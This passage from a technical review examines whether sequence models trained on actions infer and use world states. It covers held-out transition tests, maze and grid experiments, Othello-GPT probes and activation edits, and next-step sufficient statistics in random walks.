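The transition north from (2,1) is missing. The first two transitions go north and then east from (1,1) to (2,2). If the moves commute, going east and then north from (1,1) must also lead to (2,2). Since east from (1,1) leads to (2,1), north from (2,1) must lead to (2,2).

Detkov and Thomson say that seen transitions and a constraint entail a missing transition if every world that contains the seen transitions and satisfies the constraint also contains the missing one. But the model never receives the constraint. A world in which right undoes left everywhere except in state 2 would produce the same training data, so a model that predicts the missing transition correctly has generalised from the other states.

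The grid example looks easier than the real test because a reader can guess from the coordinates alone that (2,2) lies north of (2,1). Detkov and Thomson give their states arbitrary labels and choose the effects of actions at random, so a model can't interpolate between neighbouring states as it might in Karel.

Tests like this come from research on how animals and people navigate. Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, compare an agent that knows the structure of its surroundings with one that has to see every connection. In their example, the first agent can infer all 42 links from an 18-step walk that visits every place. *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* describes an experiment in which models and people saw pairs of neighbouring pictures, with certain pairs left out, and had to infer the missing links.

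### One world, two ways of training

Detkov and Thomson's worlds have 1,024 states and obey one of five kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Rule | Example of a missing transition |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | A followed by B changes nothing, and neither does B followed by A | (1, A, 2) gives (2, B, 1) |
| Commutativity | A followed by B has the same effect as B followed by A | Three sides of a square give the fourth |
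| Composition | C has the same effect as A followed by B | (1, A, 2) and (2, B, 3) give (1, C, 3) |
| Periodicity | Repeating A *k* times changes nothing | If *k* = 3, (2, A, 3) and (3, A, 1) give (1, A, 2) |
| Copy | A and B have the same effect | (1, A, 2) gives (1, B, 2) |

A random world can obey extra rules by accident, so the researchers check each one for short action sequences with equal effects and reject any world with unwanted regularities. They train on 95% of the transitions and test on the other 5%, which all follow from the seen transitions and the constraint. The training data are short paths, usually of two transitions, that never include a held-out transition. Each action in a path is picked at random from those available.

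The models learn from these paths through either next-state or compositional training, the two methods from the background section. Suppose a path goes left from state 1 to state 2, then left again to state 7:

| Training | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state, first step | 1, left | 2 |
| Next-state, second step | 1, left, 2, left | 7 |
| Compositional, first step | 1, left | 2 |
| Compositional, second step | 1, left, left | 7 |

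The only difference is the 2 in the second input. In next-state training, the latest state and action determine the answer, so the model can treat every transition as a separate fact. In compositional training, the model has to combine two actions.

Compositional training still gives the model the intermediate state as a target, and the Karel model never gets that target. Success under compositional training therefore shows what a model can infer when it learns to name states, whereas the Karel model learns to write programs.

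### What the models inferred

Detkov and Thomson tested transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (another type of sequence model), with five training runs for each setting. Models trained with next-state training fitted the transitions they had seen, but every architecture performed at chance on the held-out transitions except in the copy worlds, where the two actions are identical. With compositional training, accuracy averaged 96% on the inverse, commutativity and composition constraints and reached 100% on copy.

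Neither method worked for periodicity. Transformers trained compositionally on paths of up to eight actions, long enough to contain whole loops, still failed when repeating an action three, four or five times led back to the start. This matters for grid worlds because four right turns restore an agent's direction, and a model might not learn this even if it learns that a left turn undoes a right turn.

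Within the range tested, increasing the model's capacity didn't fix next-state training. The researchers made the transformer five times wider, enlarged the inverse world to 8,192 states and trained for up to 300,000 steps. Every next-state model learned all the seen transitions, but none averaged more than 0.4% on the unseen ones. In the smallest world, 0.4% is about two correct answers out of 510 across the five runs. A compositional model of the largest size scored 97%. That model had only about 10 million parameters, so the test doesn't settle what would happen in a large language model.

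In 64% of their wrong answers, next-state models predicted the state that a different action would have led to. For example, a model that had seen (2, left, 7) might also predict 7 for "right" from state 2, although left and right led to different states almost everywhere in training. These copying errors made up 90% of the mistakes in one type of recurrent network and 58% in transformers. Under compositional training, they averaged 36% of mistakes.

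The models had extra help in the composition worlds. If (1, C, 3) is missing, training may still include the input "1, A, B" with the answer 3, so the model only has to learn that C has the same effect as A followed by B. When Detkov and Thomson removed these shortcut paths, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. That is still far above chance, so the shortcut explains only part of the success.

The models also needed many examples of a constraint. With 922 examples of C in training, a compositional transformer recovered 93% of the missing ones. With 256 examples it recovered 24%, and with 31 only 2%. A person who noticed the rule could have applied it after a handful of cases, so these models don't seem to learn it as a single fact they can apply everywhere.

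Compositional transformers also generalised late. In the inverse world, they had learned every seen transition by step 1,200 but reached 50% on the held-out ones only at step 16,000. This delay resembles grokking, in which a model starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) reports a similar delay in transformers that had to derive new facts from ones they had learned. A short training run can therefore make a model look incapable of an inference it would learn to make later. Next-state models trained for 150,000 steps in the same world, so they probably didn't fail for lack of time.

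However, a late jump in accuracy doesn't show how the model makes the inference. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers followed the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before and after grokking. In that study, grokking mostly connected memorised facts to a structure the model already had.

### When one inference depends on another

Some missing transitions can be inferred only after other missing ones have been. For example, a grid might have three columns and two rows, with training that includes every move east and the move north from (1,1), but not the moves north from (2,1) or (3,1). As before, the left-hand square implies that north from (2,1) leads to (2,2). Given that result, the right-hand square implies that north from (3,1) leads to (3,2).

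Detkov and Thomson define a transition's proof depth as the smallest number of inference rounds needed to derive it. In the strip, north from (2,1) has depth 1 and north from (3,1) has depth 2. To test the effect of depth, they built commutative worlds with held-out transitions at depths 1 to 8 and trained transformers compositionally for 1.5 million steps.

With paths of two actions, the transformers recovered 95% of transitions at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. Beyond depth 4, they did no better than chance. If they could apply the rule as reliably to inferred transitions as to seen ones, accuracy at depth 2 should be about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), or somewhat less where the inference needs several missing transitions. The actual figure of 49% suggests that the models have trouble building on what they have inferred.

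Longer paths greatly improved accuracy at depth 2, to about 92% with three actions per path and 95% with four. Accuracy at greater depths also improved, but levelled off at roughly 10% with three actions and 20% with four. The number of training steps was the same, but a path of four actions provides twice as many correct answers as a path of two, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training signal rather than the length of the paths.

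The models also learned the transitions in order of depth. With paths of four actions, they reached half their final accuracy after 26,000 steps at depth 1, 50,000 at depth 2, 102,000 at depth 3 and 236,000 at depth 4. Only 3% of correct inferences came before the models had inferred the missing transitions that the proof depended on. When the researchers shuffled transitions of the same depth, to break these dependencies while keeping the timing, the figure was 11%. This fits a process in which one inference supports the next, although the researchers didn't look for that process in the activations.

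### The same comparison in 3D scenes and sentences

In real environments, constraints usually have exceptions. The four-by-four world from the background section has a wall at (4,2). An agent that can step in any direction from (3,1) ends at (3,2) after "north, east" and at (4,1) after "east, north", because the wall blocks the second move in both cases. The two moves therefore don't commute there.

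Detkov and Thomson repeated their comparison in AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D environment in which an agent steps left, right, forward or backward. Because of collisions, the inverse and commutativity constraints held only about 80% of the time, and the researchers took the held-out transitions from places where they held. Transformers had to predict what the agent would see next. Since neighbouring views look alike, a baseline shifted the pixels of the current image.

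| Method | Inverse | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the pixels | 41% | 44% |
| Next-observation training | 50% | 51% |
| Compositional training | 83% | 93% |

When the transformers predicted the state itself, without an image, accuracy fell to chance with next-state training but reached 94% and 98% with compositional training. The higher next-observation scores therefore probably came from visual similarity.

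An experiment with language models comes closer to the Karel case. Researchers fine-tuned models on family relations, using either "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" or "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The second sentence omits Ines, both as input and as a target, though the models also trained on sentences about single relations. The second phrasing raised accuracy on held-out facts from about 1% to 73% for composition (parent of a parent) and 45% for inverses (predecessor and successor). A model can therefore benefit from combining steps even when the sentence doesn't name the intermediate result.

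### A fixed world or a new one each time

Next-state training sometimes succeeds, however. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, trained GPT-2 on walks through 100,000 three-by-three grids. The text names every location along the way, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", so this is also a next-state format. The model could close loops in grids it had never seen. For instance, after "uq NORTH sx EAST tp SOUTH ec WEST", the next location should be "uq", although the walk had never gone from "ec" to "uq" before.

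The results probably differ because each grid has its own random labels. In one fixed world, a model can fit the training data by storing every transition. When the labels change from grid to grid, stored transitions don't carry over, so the model has to learn how directions relate. Detkov and Thomson's result therefore applies to next-state training in a fixed world, not to the format in general.

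A model can still use shortcuts when the labels are new. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained a smaller GPT-2 on random walks in a million relabelled four-by-four grids. After two or three steps, its next moves were always valid, but it strongly favoured reversing the last move, which is always possible. Accuracy fell to 71% after about 11 steps and rose above 96% beyond 30, as this preference faded. The same habit can produce correct answers on short loops, because a model can complete "ab EAST cd WEST" by repeating the label before last. But the model also scored 100% on walks that visited every location and then returned to the start, which reversing the last move can't explain.

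Similarly, models can fail to infer from facts stored in their weights what they can infer from text in the prompt. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained transformers on 20,000 relations and 19,800 of their reversals, then tested them on the 200 missing reversals. The models scored close to zero, although they could recall the original facts and could reverse a relation when it appeared in the prompt. The training data included 99% of the reversals, which is plenty of evidence for the rule.

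### Predictors that ignore the action

A model can also fit its data perfectly without learning what actions do. Suppose every recorded agent at (1,2) facing east moves forward. A predictor that ignores the action and always predicts "(2,2), facing east" for this state is right on every recorded example. It makes the same prediction for "turn left", which is wrong.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, put this argument in general form. Let T(s, a) be the true next state, and let the expert who produced the data always choose the action π(s) in state s. The following predictor makes no errors on the expert's runs:

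prediction(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action *a*, so the predictor gives the same answer for every action in a given state. It must fail on some new combination of a familiar state and a familiar action, because that answer can't be right for two actions with different results. Detkov and Thomson's models couldn't fit their data this way, because the paths used random actions.

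The AnyGoal experiments used simulated tasks with continuous movement. In one, the models trained on runs in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The researchers then used them to plan how the agent could reach a corner while avoiding the block, which requires only familiar positions and actions. The success rate of one model that learns from images fell from 84.7% to 27.3%, while another stayed at about 85%. A predictor that received the true positions improved from 92.7% to 100%, so it evidently hadn't ignored the actions. The first model's failure may have had as much to do with interpreting images as with prediction.

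Nam and colleagues also replaced recorded actions with different ones and measured how much a model's internal predictions changed. The predictions changed less in situations where the experts nearly always behaved alike. This suggests that the model relied partly on what experts usually do, but it doesn't show that the predictions were wrong.

This argument is a reason for doubt about BabyAI, because all the runs come from a bot heading for its target. The starting board, the instruction and the number of steps taken may largely determine the bot's location. When Yun and colleagues removed the instructions, location accuracy fell, even though the board and the actions still determined the location. Some of the original accuracy may therefore have come from anticipating the bot's route. Probing the model on random actions would help show how much.

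### Training and testing on different mazes

In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, the actions are random and no test maze appears in training. A model receives a map and an action and must predict the agent's new position. A small transformer scored 100% on three-by-three mazes with 2,211 training examples. On four-by-five mazes, it scored 82.5% with about as many examples and 100% with three times as many.

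A perfect score on new mazes shows that the model isn't just recalling old ones, but it may have seen every local situation in training. A three-by-three board has nine cells and four directions, and a wall either blocks the move or doesn't, so there are at most 72 cases, with about 30 training examples for each. A four-by-five board has up to 160 cases, with about 14 examples for each. The larger board's need for more data would make sense if the transformer learned many of these cases separately instead of learning one rule for the whole board.

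A second task gives the map and several actions, with only the final position as the target. The same kind of transformer scored 97.9% on four-step runs in three-by-three mazes and 95.1% on two-step runs in four-by-four mazes. Adding general-purpose memory didn't help. On the four-step task, the transformer with this memory fitted its training data perfectly but scored 97.5% on new mazes. A transformer with a two-dimensional memory, updated after each action, scored 100% on both tasks. It received no intermediate positions, so it had learned how to carry the necessary information forward from just the map, the actions and the final position.

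### Which splits rule out memorised transitions

| Test cases | What they rule out | What memory could still provide |
|---|---|---|
| New runs in a familiar world | Recall of the whole run | Every transition in it |
| Runs of a length missing from training, as in Karel | Recall of outcomes at that length | The effect of each step |
| New mazes | Recall of transitions in that maze | The same local situation in another maze |
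| New labels for every grid | Recall of any labelled transition | Habits such as reversing the last move |
| New goals, as in AnyGoal | Predictors that ignore the action everywhere | Rare examples of the tested combinations |
| Entailed transitions missing from a fixed world | Recall of the missing transition | The same outcome under another description, unless shortcut paths are also missing |

Only the last split removes a specific transition from an otherwise familiar world, and neither the Karel nor the BabyAI experiment used it. A Karel version could leave out every run in which the robot turns left while facing south. The result of that turn would still follow from the other turns, because a right turn takes the robot from east to south and a left turn reverses a right turn. The researchers would also have to leave those left turns out of the probe's training data, since otherwise the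 probe could learn the answer from them.

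## Does the model use the states it encodes?

A model can infer a state correctly and encode it so that a simple probe can read it, yet not use it to choose its output. A probe measures what the activations contain, but later layers may not use all of that information. The BabyAI probes recovered a little information even from a transformer with random weights, which had not learned to use it. A readable state can also be correlated with something else that the model does use, such as the step count suggested earlier for BabyAI.

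Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that an internal state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Probes test only whether the state carries the information. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing works, but to a driver who steers by it, it represents only the streets, because the driver doesn't use the information about the ink.

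Testing the others requires an intervention. Suppose agents in the four-by-four world are heading for (3,2). After "turn right, move", the agent is at (2,2) facing east, and the model predicts "move". If the model uses the encoded direction, changing east to north in the activations should make it predict "turn right". A drop in the probability of "move" isn't enough, since almost any damage to the activations could cause that. The researcher should also try random edits of the same size, and equally large edits to features that don't affect the next action. Neither should produce the switch to "turn right".

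Rinard told MIT News that the Karel experiments weren't designed to test whether the model uses the states it encodes. Neither they nor the BabyAI study included such edits, so the evidence has to come from other models.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

The best-studied case is Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and the players take turns adding one. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can flip discs several tiles away, and the game record doesn't include these flips.

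In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such records. Some of them later proposed the definition of "world model" given in the background section. The model has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile on which a player can place a disc. It never receives a board, the rules, any information about which tiles are neighbours, or the starting position, which is the same in every game.

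One version of the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Another was trained on about 140,000 games between expert players, with a fifth of them held out for validation. On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on expert games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version on data with no games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate on ordinary test games was only 0.02%. The model can't have recalled the missing games as whole sequences. Yetman takes this as strong evidence that the model doesn't work like a look-up table, but accepts that such tests don't prove that it uses representations.

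However, the model could still pass this test by relying on memorized local patterns. C5 still occurs as a later move in the remaining games, and the same short lines of discs form and flip around every tile whatever the opening. The model may therefore have seen nearly every local situation that occurs in the missing quarter. In this respect, the test is closer to the new mazes in the previous section than to the missing transitions.

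### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes on the model trained on random games were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with at least 25.4% on the random-weight network. They concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form.

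Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had been inaccurate because of how the discs were labelled. They labelled discs "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe on the same model was up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes using black and white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so translating it into a colour requires knowing whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it computes a weighted sum, which can't reverse the meaning of one feature according to the value of another.

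The linear probe's poor results for direction in Karel could have the same explanation. The model may encode direction in other terms, such as the number of quarter turns since the start, which a weighted sum couldn't convert into north, east, south or west.

In October 2026, Garg applied the floor-and-headroom method to both kinds of label. The floor for Othello comes from predictors that are given who placed each disc and when, but do not simulate flips.

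| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 80% | 74% | −30% |
| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | 81% | 99% | 92% |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks them. The mine/theirs probe's accuracy is still evidence of tracking, because knowing who placed each disc gives the right answer only 81% of the time. The nonlinear probe's result falls between these two. Its 89% accuracy is well below the original probe's 98%, which may have more to do with how Garg trained the decoders than with Othello-GPT. Even a probe that closes most of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy only shows what the activations contain, and Garg says the method doesn't test whether the model causally uses that information.

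### Editing the board

Othello's rules make it easy to predict what an edit should do. Suppose it is my turn, A3 is empty, B3 holds your disc and C3 holds mine. I can play A3 because that would trap B3. If B3 were mine, playing A3 would trap nothing in that row, so it would be illegal unless it trapped discs along another line. Changing one encoded disc should therefore add some legal moves, remove others and leave the rest unchanged.

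Li and colleagues used their nonlinear probe to make such edits. If x is the activation vector, B′ the desired board and L the probe's loss when the correct answer is B′, they repeatedly apply the update

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of each step. This changes the vector until the probe reports the new disc. They edit the vector at the latest move in a middle layer and then do so again in every later layer. After an edit to a single layer, the next layer can restore the original disc, because it still has access to unedited information from earlier in the game.

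Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler edit works. At each layer, they add a multiple of the direction in activation space that their linear probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty". They also subtract a direction for "flipped", which should cancel the latest flip.

To score an edit, both groups take the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They then count the illegal moves among these predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

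| Edit | Source | Errors with no edit | Errors after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, reachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc, unreachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Cancel a flip | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The strongest evidence comes from the unreachable boards. No legal game leads to them, so the training games contained no examples of which moves to predict there, yet the model's predictions fit these boards almost perfectly.

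These experiments compare each edit with no edit, so they don't show the effect of a random edit of the same size. This gap would be serious if the researchers had measured only whether the predictions changed, but they also measured whether the new predictions were right for the edited board. The model averaged about one error per ten cases, which random damage is very unlikely to achieve. Othello-GPT is therefore strong evidence that a model trained only on actions can track a state it has never seen and use it to choose its output.

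The encoded board may not be the model's only route to a legal move. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probe first read the whole board correctly with the layer where the model's predictions first became correct. From about the middle of the game, the predictions sometimes became correct in an earlier layer, and this happened more often towards the end. The pattern remained when the probe had to be correct on only 90% of the board, or only on the tiles that made each move legal. Late in the game, most empty tiles are legal moves, so a simpler method may often be enough. Yet editing the encoded board after move 30 still worked, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that the model has several circuits for the same task. A successful edit therefore shows that an encoded state can determine the output, but not that the model always depends on it.

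### One board, many local rules

Even if the model uses the board it encodes, it could compute that board with a large collection of special-case rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a short decision tree to each neuron in the model's feed-forward networks to predict its activity from the board, the latest move and the latest flips. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. In an example from earlier work, a neuron roughly follows the rule "if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's."

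To test whether the neurons matter, Singh and colleagues picked a tile and a line of discs that can make it a legal move, then switched off the neurons whose trees matched that line. They did this in target positions, where that line made the tile legal, and in control positions, where a different line did. The probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of the target positions and 9.4% of the controls. The damage is specific, but the model still gave the move a substantial probability in most target positions, so other mechanisms must contribute.

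These findings are compatible with the editing results. The model may use the local rules to update the board and read legal moves from it. But the findings make it less likely that Othello-GPT has one general rule for trapping discs. Similarly, a Karel model could maintain a usable state with separate rules for a robot at the edge, next to an obstacle or in the open.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue more broadly that models learn the board, partly because they distrust probes, which can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello and learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. The mapped activations were highly similar, and the researchers consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes. But it is weak evidence that the models use a learned board to predict moves. The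 final layer feeds directly into the prediction, so models that predict the same legal moves will tend to have similar final layers however they arrived at those predictions.

The tests of play are more informative. With all the synthetic games, less than 0.1% of each model's next-move predictions were illegal. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of the results were wrong, whereas two independent 0.1% chances of error would give only about 0.2%. Whatever the models use to predict the next move evidently works less well when they have to continue from their own output.

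### Adding and removing passages in a maze

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports similar edits in transformers that find routes through mazes, a task that involves moving between cells, unlike Othello. The input lists every connection between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, followed by the start and the target. The model then outputs the path. The two models, Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, respectively.

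The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Terry, a single feature at the semicolon indicated whether a given connection was present. Stan had one feature for the specific connection and another shared by all connections.

To add a passage, Spies and colleagues set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the model then wrote the correct path for the altered maze, for example by taking a shortcut that the text didn't contain. Passing the activations through the autoencoder without editing any feature didn't change the model's behaviour, so the autoencoder alone didn't cause the effects of the edits.

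Stan followed an added passage in 35% of cases, but every attempt to remove a passage failed. These failures aren't evidence that Stan doesn't use the features, because the removal tests began with mazes that had an extra connection, and Stan couldn't solve mazes with more connections than those in its training data. It did better when the extra connection was only in its activations than when it was in the text.

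Terry could handle longer inputs, so its asymmetry needs another explanation. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possibility is that the edit leaves copies of the connection behind. The prompt still contains the connection's two cells, so later layers could recover it. This would make removing a connection harder than adding one, since every copy must be deleted but only one needs to be added.

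Mazes are closer than Othello to the worlds of Karel and BabyAI, but these edits change the model's representation of a map it received in full, not of a position it has to update after each action. Earlier attempts to edit maze models with linear probes had failed. Spies and colleagues attribute this to the shared feature, which an edit along a single direction would also disturb. A similar failure in Karel or BabyAI therefore wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use the state.

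### Finding a goal without tracing the path

A model can also navigate well without using the states an observer would expect it to need. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in five-by-five grids. The prompt records an exploration of the grid, giving the state, action, next state and any reward for each step. Each state is a random-looking list of ten numbers, new for every grid. The model is then given a query state and must choose the best action from there.

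To plan a path, the model would have to look up the states between the query and the goal. To test for this, the researchers blocked the query from attending to any step of the record that involved a chosen state, one layer at a time, and measured the change in loss. Blocking the intermediate states on the path made little difference. Blocking states near the query or the goal harmed performance, but only in layer 2.

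Fang and Rajan propose that the model instead arranges the grid's states in a plane, calculates the direction of the goal and moves that way. Consistent with this, probes could read the query's coordinates and the angle from there to the goal by layer 2. The proposal would also explain why the model took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, often through states missing from the record.

The study also includes a misleading probe result. A linear probe could accurately read a state's value, which is the total future reward expected from it, with later rewards counting for less. Many standard algorithms use such values to choose actions. But the probe was more accurate for a value based on straight-line distance to the goal than for one based on the four moves available. The model probably encoded the geometry of the grid, and the apparent values followed from that.

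The blocking experiment cut only the query's direct access to intermediate states. The steps in the record could still exchange information with one another, so the result doesn't rule out that the model uses those states. In a second task, with mazes shaped like branching trees, the model used the path before the query retrieved any information. Earlier layers had already marked which steps lay on the route from the root of the tree to the reward, so the last layer needed only the steps involving the query state.

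A third possibility for BabyAI, besides planning a route and counting steps, is that the blindfolded model compares the agent's current location with the target's and moves the agent toward the target. This would use the location without representing the path ahead. The Karel model could likewise compare the robot's current position with its position in the output grid, as in the breadcrumbs explanation from the Karel section.

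### A grid in the activations that doesn't help

General-purpose language models can form a representation and then make little use of it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation that a probe can read in a given context "deployable" if it plays a causal role in the response and "inert" if it does not.

They assigned unrelated words to the cells of a grid and gave four open-weight models a long random walk through it, written as a list of words. Earlier work had found that the activations for the words gradually take on the shape of the grid. To measure this, the researchers compare the activations h of neighbouring words:

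E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. Dividing E by the same sum over all pairs of words gives a score that falls as neighbours become more alike relative to other pairs. The score fell as the walk went on, so the models were encoding the grid.

When the walk was part of the models' own unfinished reply, they reliably continued it with a neighbouring word. They often failed when the same walk was in the user's message and the reply began a few tokens later. The grid was at least as clear in the activations in the second case, so a worse representation can't explain the failure. The models may also have succeeded in the first case without using the grid, since a model can continue a walk by repeating a pair of neighbours it has already seen.

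A second task required the grid more directly. After the walk, the models saw examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two cells below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, they were right about 40% of the time. That figure may overstate their use of the grid, because a model could be right a third of the time by guessing among the words that don't appear in the examples or the question. Only eight words have a cell two steps below them, and the prompt gives six of these as examples. The examples and the question therefore use 13 of the 16 words, leaving three to guess from. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could infer the rule when they had the layout in a usable form.

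Lepori and colleagues also found that the words encoded the grid less clearly in the examples than in the walk. Part of the problem may therefore be that the representation doesn't carry over to where the model would use it. They infer that the representation is inert mainly from such failures, not from editing it, which would be a more direct test. The reasoning models they tested, which write out intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable.

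This doesn't make it likely that the Karel and BabyAI states are unused. Those models were trained only on one task, and any use of the state that improved predictions would have lowered the loss. The language models formed their grids from a single prompt, without that training pressure to use them. The study is more relevant to whether a model that uses a state for one purpose can also use it for another. A BabyAI model that relies on the agent's location to reach a key might still be unable to use it to return to the start.

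### Edits for Karel and BabyAI

Researchers have changed the next move in models of taxi routes and Rubik's Cubes by editing the encoded state. Similar edits would be possible in both central experiments.

In Karel, the edit should target the state already reached. What Jin and Rinard call the current state results from the operation that the model is about to write, so editing it could simply replace one chosen operation with another without showing how the model chooses. The edit would also have to be consistent across the five input grids, for instance by turning every encoded robot a quarter turn to the left. A model that uses these states and was about to write "move" should then write "turnRight" first. Because the published probes read an average over all layers, researchers would probably need new ones for individual layers.

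In BabyAI, researchers could edit the agent's encoded location when the model is about to move forward, shifting it to the far side of the target. If the model uses this location, it should turn instead. An equally large shift to a cell from which moving forward is still correct should not change the model's action. To distinguish location from a count of steps, researchers could include runs in which an obstacle blocks a move, so that the count goes up but the agent stays in place. The bot's training runs probably contain few such cases, so the model might also need to train on some random actions.

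## How much of the state does next-step prediction require?

A model's next-token loss falls only when its predictions improve, so training favours tracking any part of the state that changes the probabilities of the next token. It does not directly favour tracking the rest. For example, if the recorded agents would always move forward from either of two cells, the model can predict that move without distinguishing between the cells.

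It is hard to work out how much of the state a Karel or BabyAI model could ignore. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* studies random walks simple enough to calculate this exactly.

### A walk that has to end on time

A walker starts at (0,0) on an unbounded grid and takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down. It must end at a fixed point, and all 20-step routes to that point are equally likely. The moves are the only tokens.

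The formula for the next move is simplest in diagonal coordinates, u = x + y and v = x − y, because every move changes each of them by exactly 1. "Right" adds 1 to both and "left" subtracts 1 from both. "Up" adds 1 to u and subtracts 1 from v, and "down" does the opposite. If the endpoint has coordinates (p_u, p_v) and τ steps remain, then

P(move) = ¼ (1 + μΔu)(1 + νΔv), where μ = (p_u − u)/τ and ν = (p_v − v)/τ

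Here Δu and Δv are the changes that the move makes, and μ and ν are the average changes per step that the walker still needs. Suppose that the endpoint is (0,0) and the walker is at (2,0) after 8 steps. Then u = v = 2 and τ = 12, so μ = ν = −1/6:

| Move | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | ¼ × 5/6 × 5/6 | 0.174 |
| Left | ¼ × 7/6 × 7/6 | 0.340 |
| Up | ¼ × 5/6 × 7/6 | 0.243 |
| Down | ¼ × 7/6 × 5/6 | 0.243 |

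A model that ignored the walker's history would give each move a probability of 0.25, for a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.386. A model with the exact probabilities would have an average loss of about 1.358 in this state. The difference is only 2%, but it is enough to make tracking the walker worthwhile, even though no token identifies its cell.

### What a summary of the past has to keep

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past does. How much it must contain depends on what it has to predict. If h is the history and S(h) the summary, there are two standards:

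Next step: P(next move | S(h)) = P(next move | h)

Whole future: P(all later moves | S(h)) = P(all later moves | h)

With one endpoint, μ and ν are enough to predict the next step, but predicting the whole future takes a summary such as the walker's position and the time. A summary that is enough for the whole future is always enough for the next step, but the reverse isn't true. At (0,0), for instance, all four moves have a probability of 0.25 whether the walker has taken two steps or six. If it then moves right, the probability of a second "right" is 0.221 in the two-step case and 0.213 in the six-step case, because the walker has fewer steps left to return after six.

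A perfect next-token predictor has to get both of those later probabilities right. A transformer could still treat the two cases identically at (0,0), because its attention can read all the earlier moves again one step later. The model as a whole must be able to compute the time, but the activations at a given token need only contain enough for the next prediction. A recurrent network passes a fixed-size vector from step to step and can't reread its input, so that vector has to keep the two cases distinct.

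### Position first, predictions later

The researchers trained small transformers on the first eight moves of these walks, so no training sequence showed how a walk ended. In one variant, the walker returned to its starting cell. In another, it ended at (−4,0) or (4,0) with equal probability. In a third, it returned to the start while avoiding obstacles at (−3,0), (−1,0), (1,0) and (3,0). The transformers reached essentially the lowest possible loss on all three.

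Just after the first layer's attention update, linear probes could read x/t, y/t and log t from the activations, where t is the number of moves so far. The researchers also ran the fit in reverse, predicting the activations from these three values, which accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation. Position and time therefore make up most of what the activations contain at this stage.

Near the output, the activations instead matched the log-probabilities of the four moves. This was almost inevitable, as the paper acknowledges, because the model computes its predictions from those activations with a linear map.

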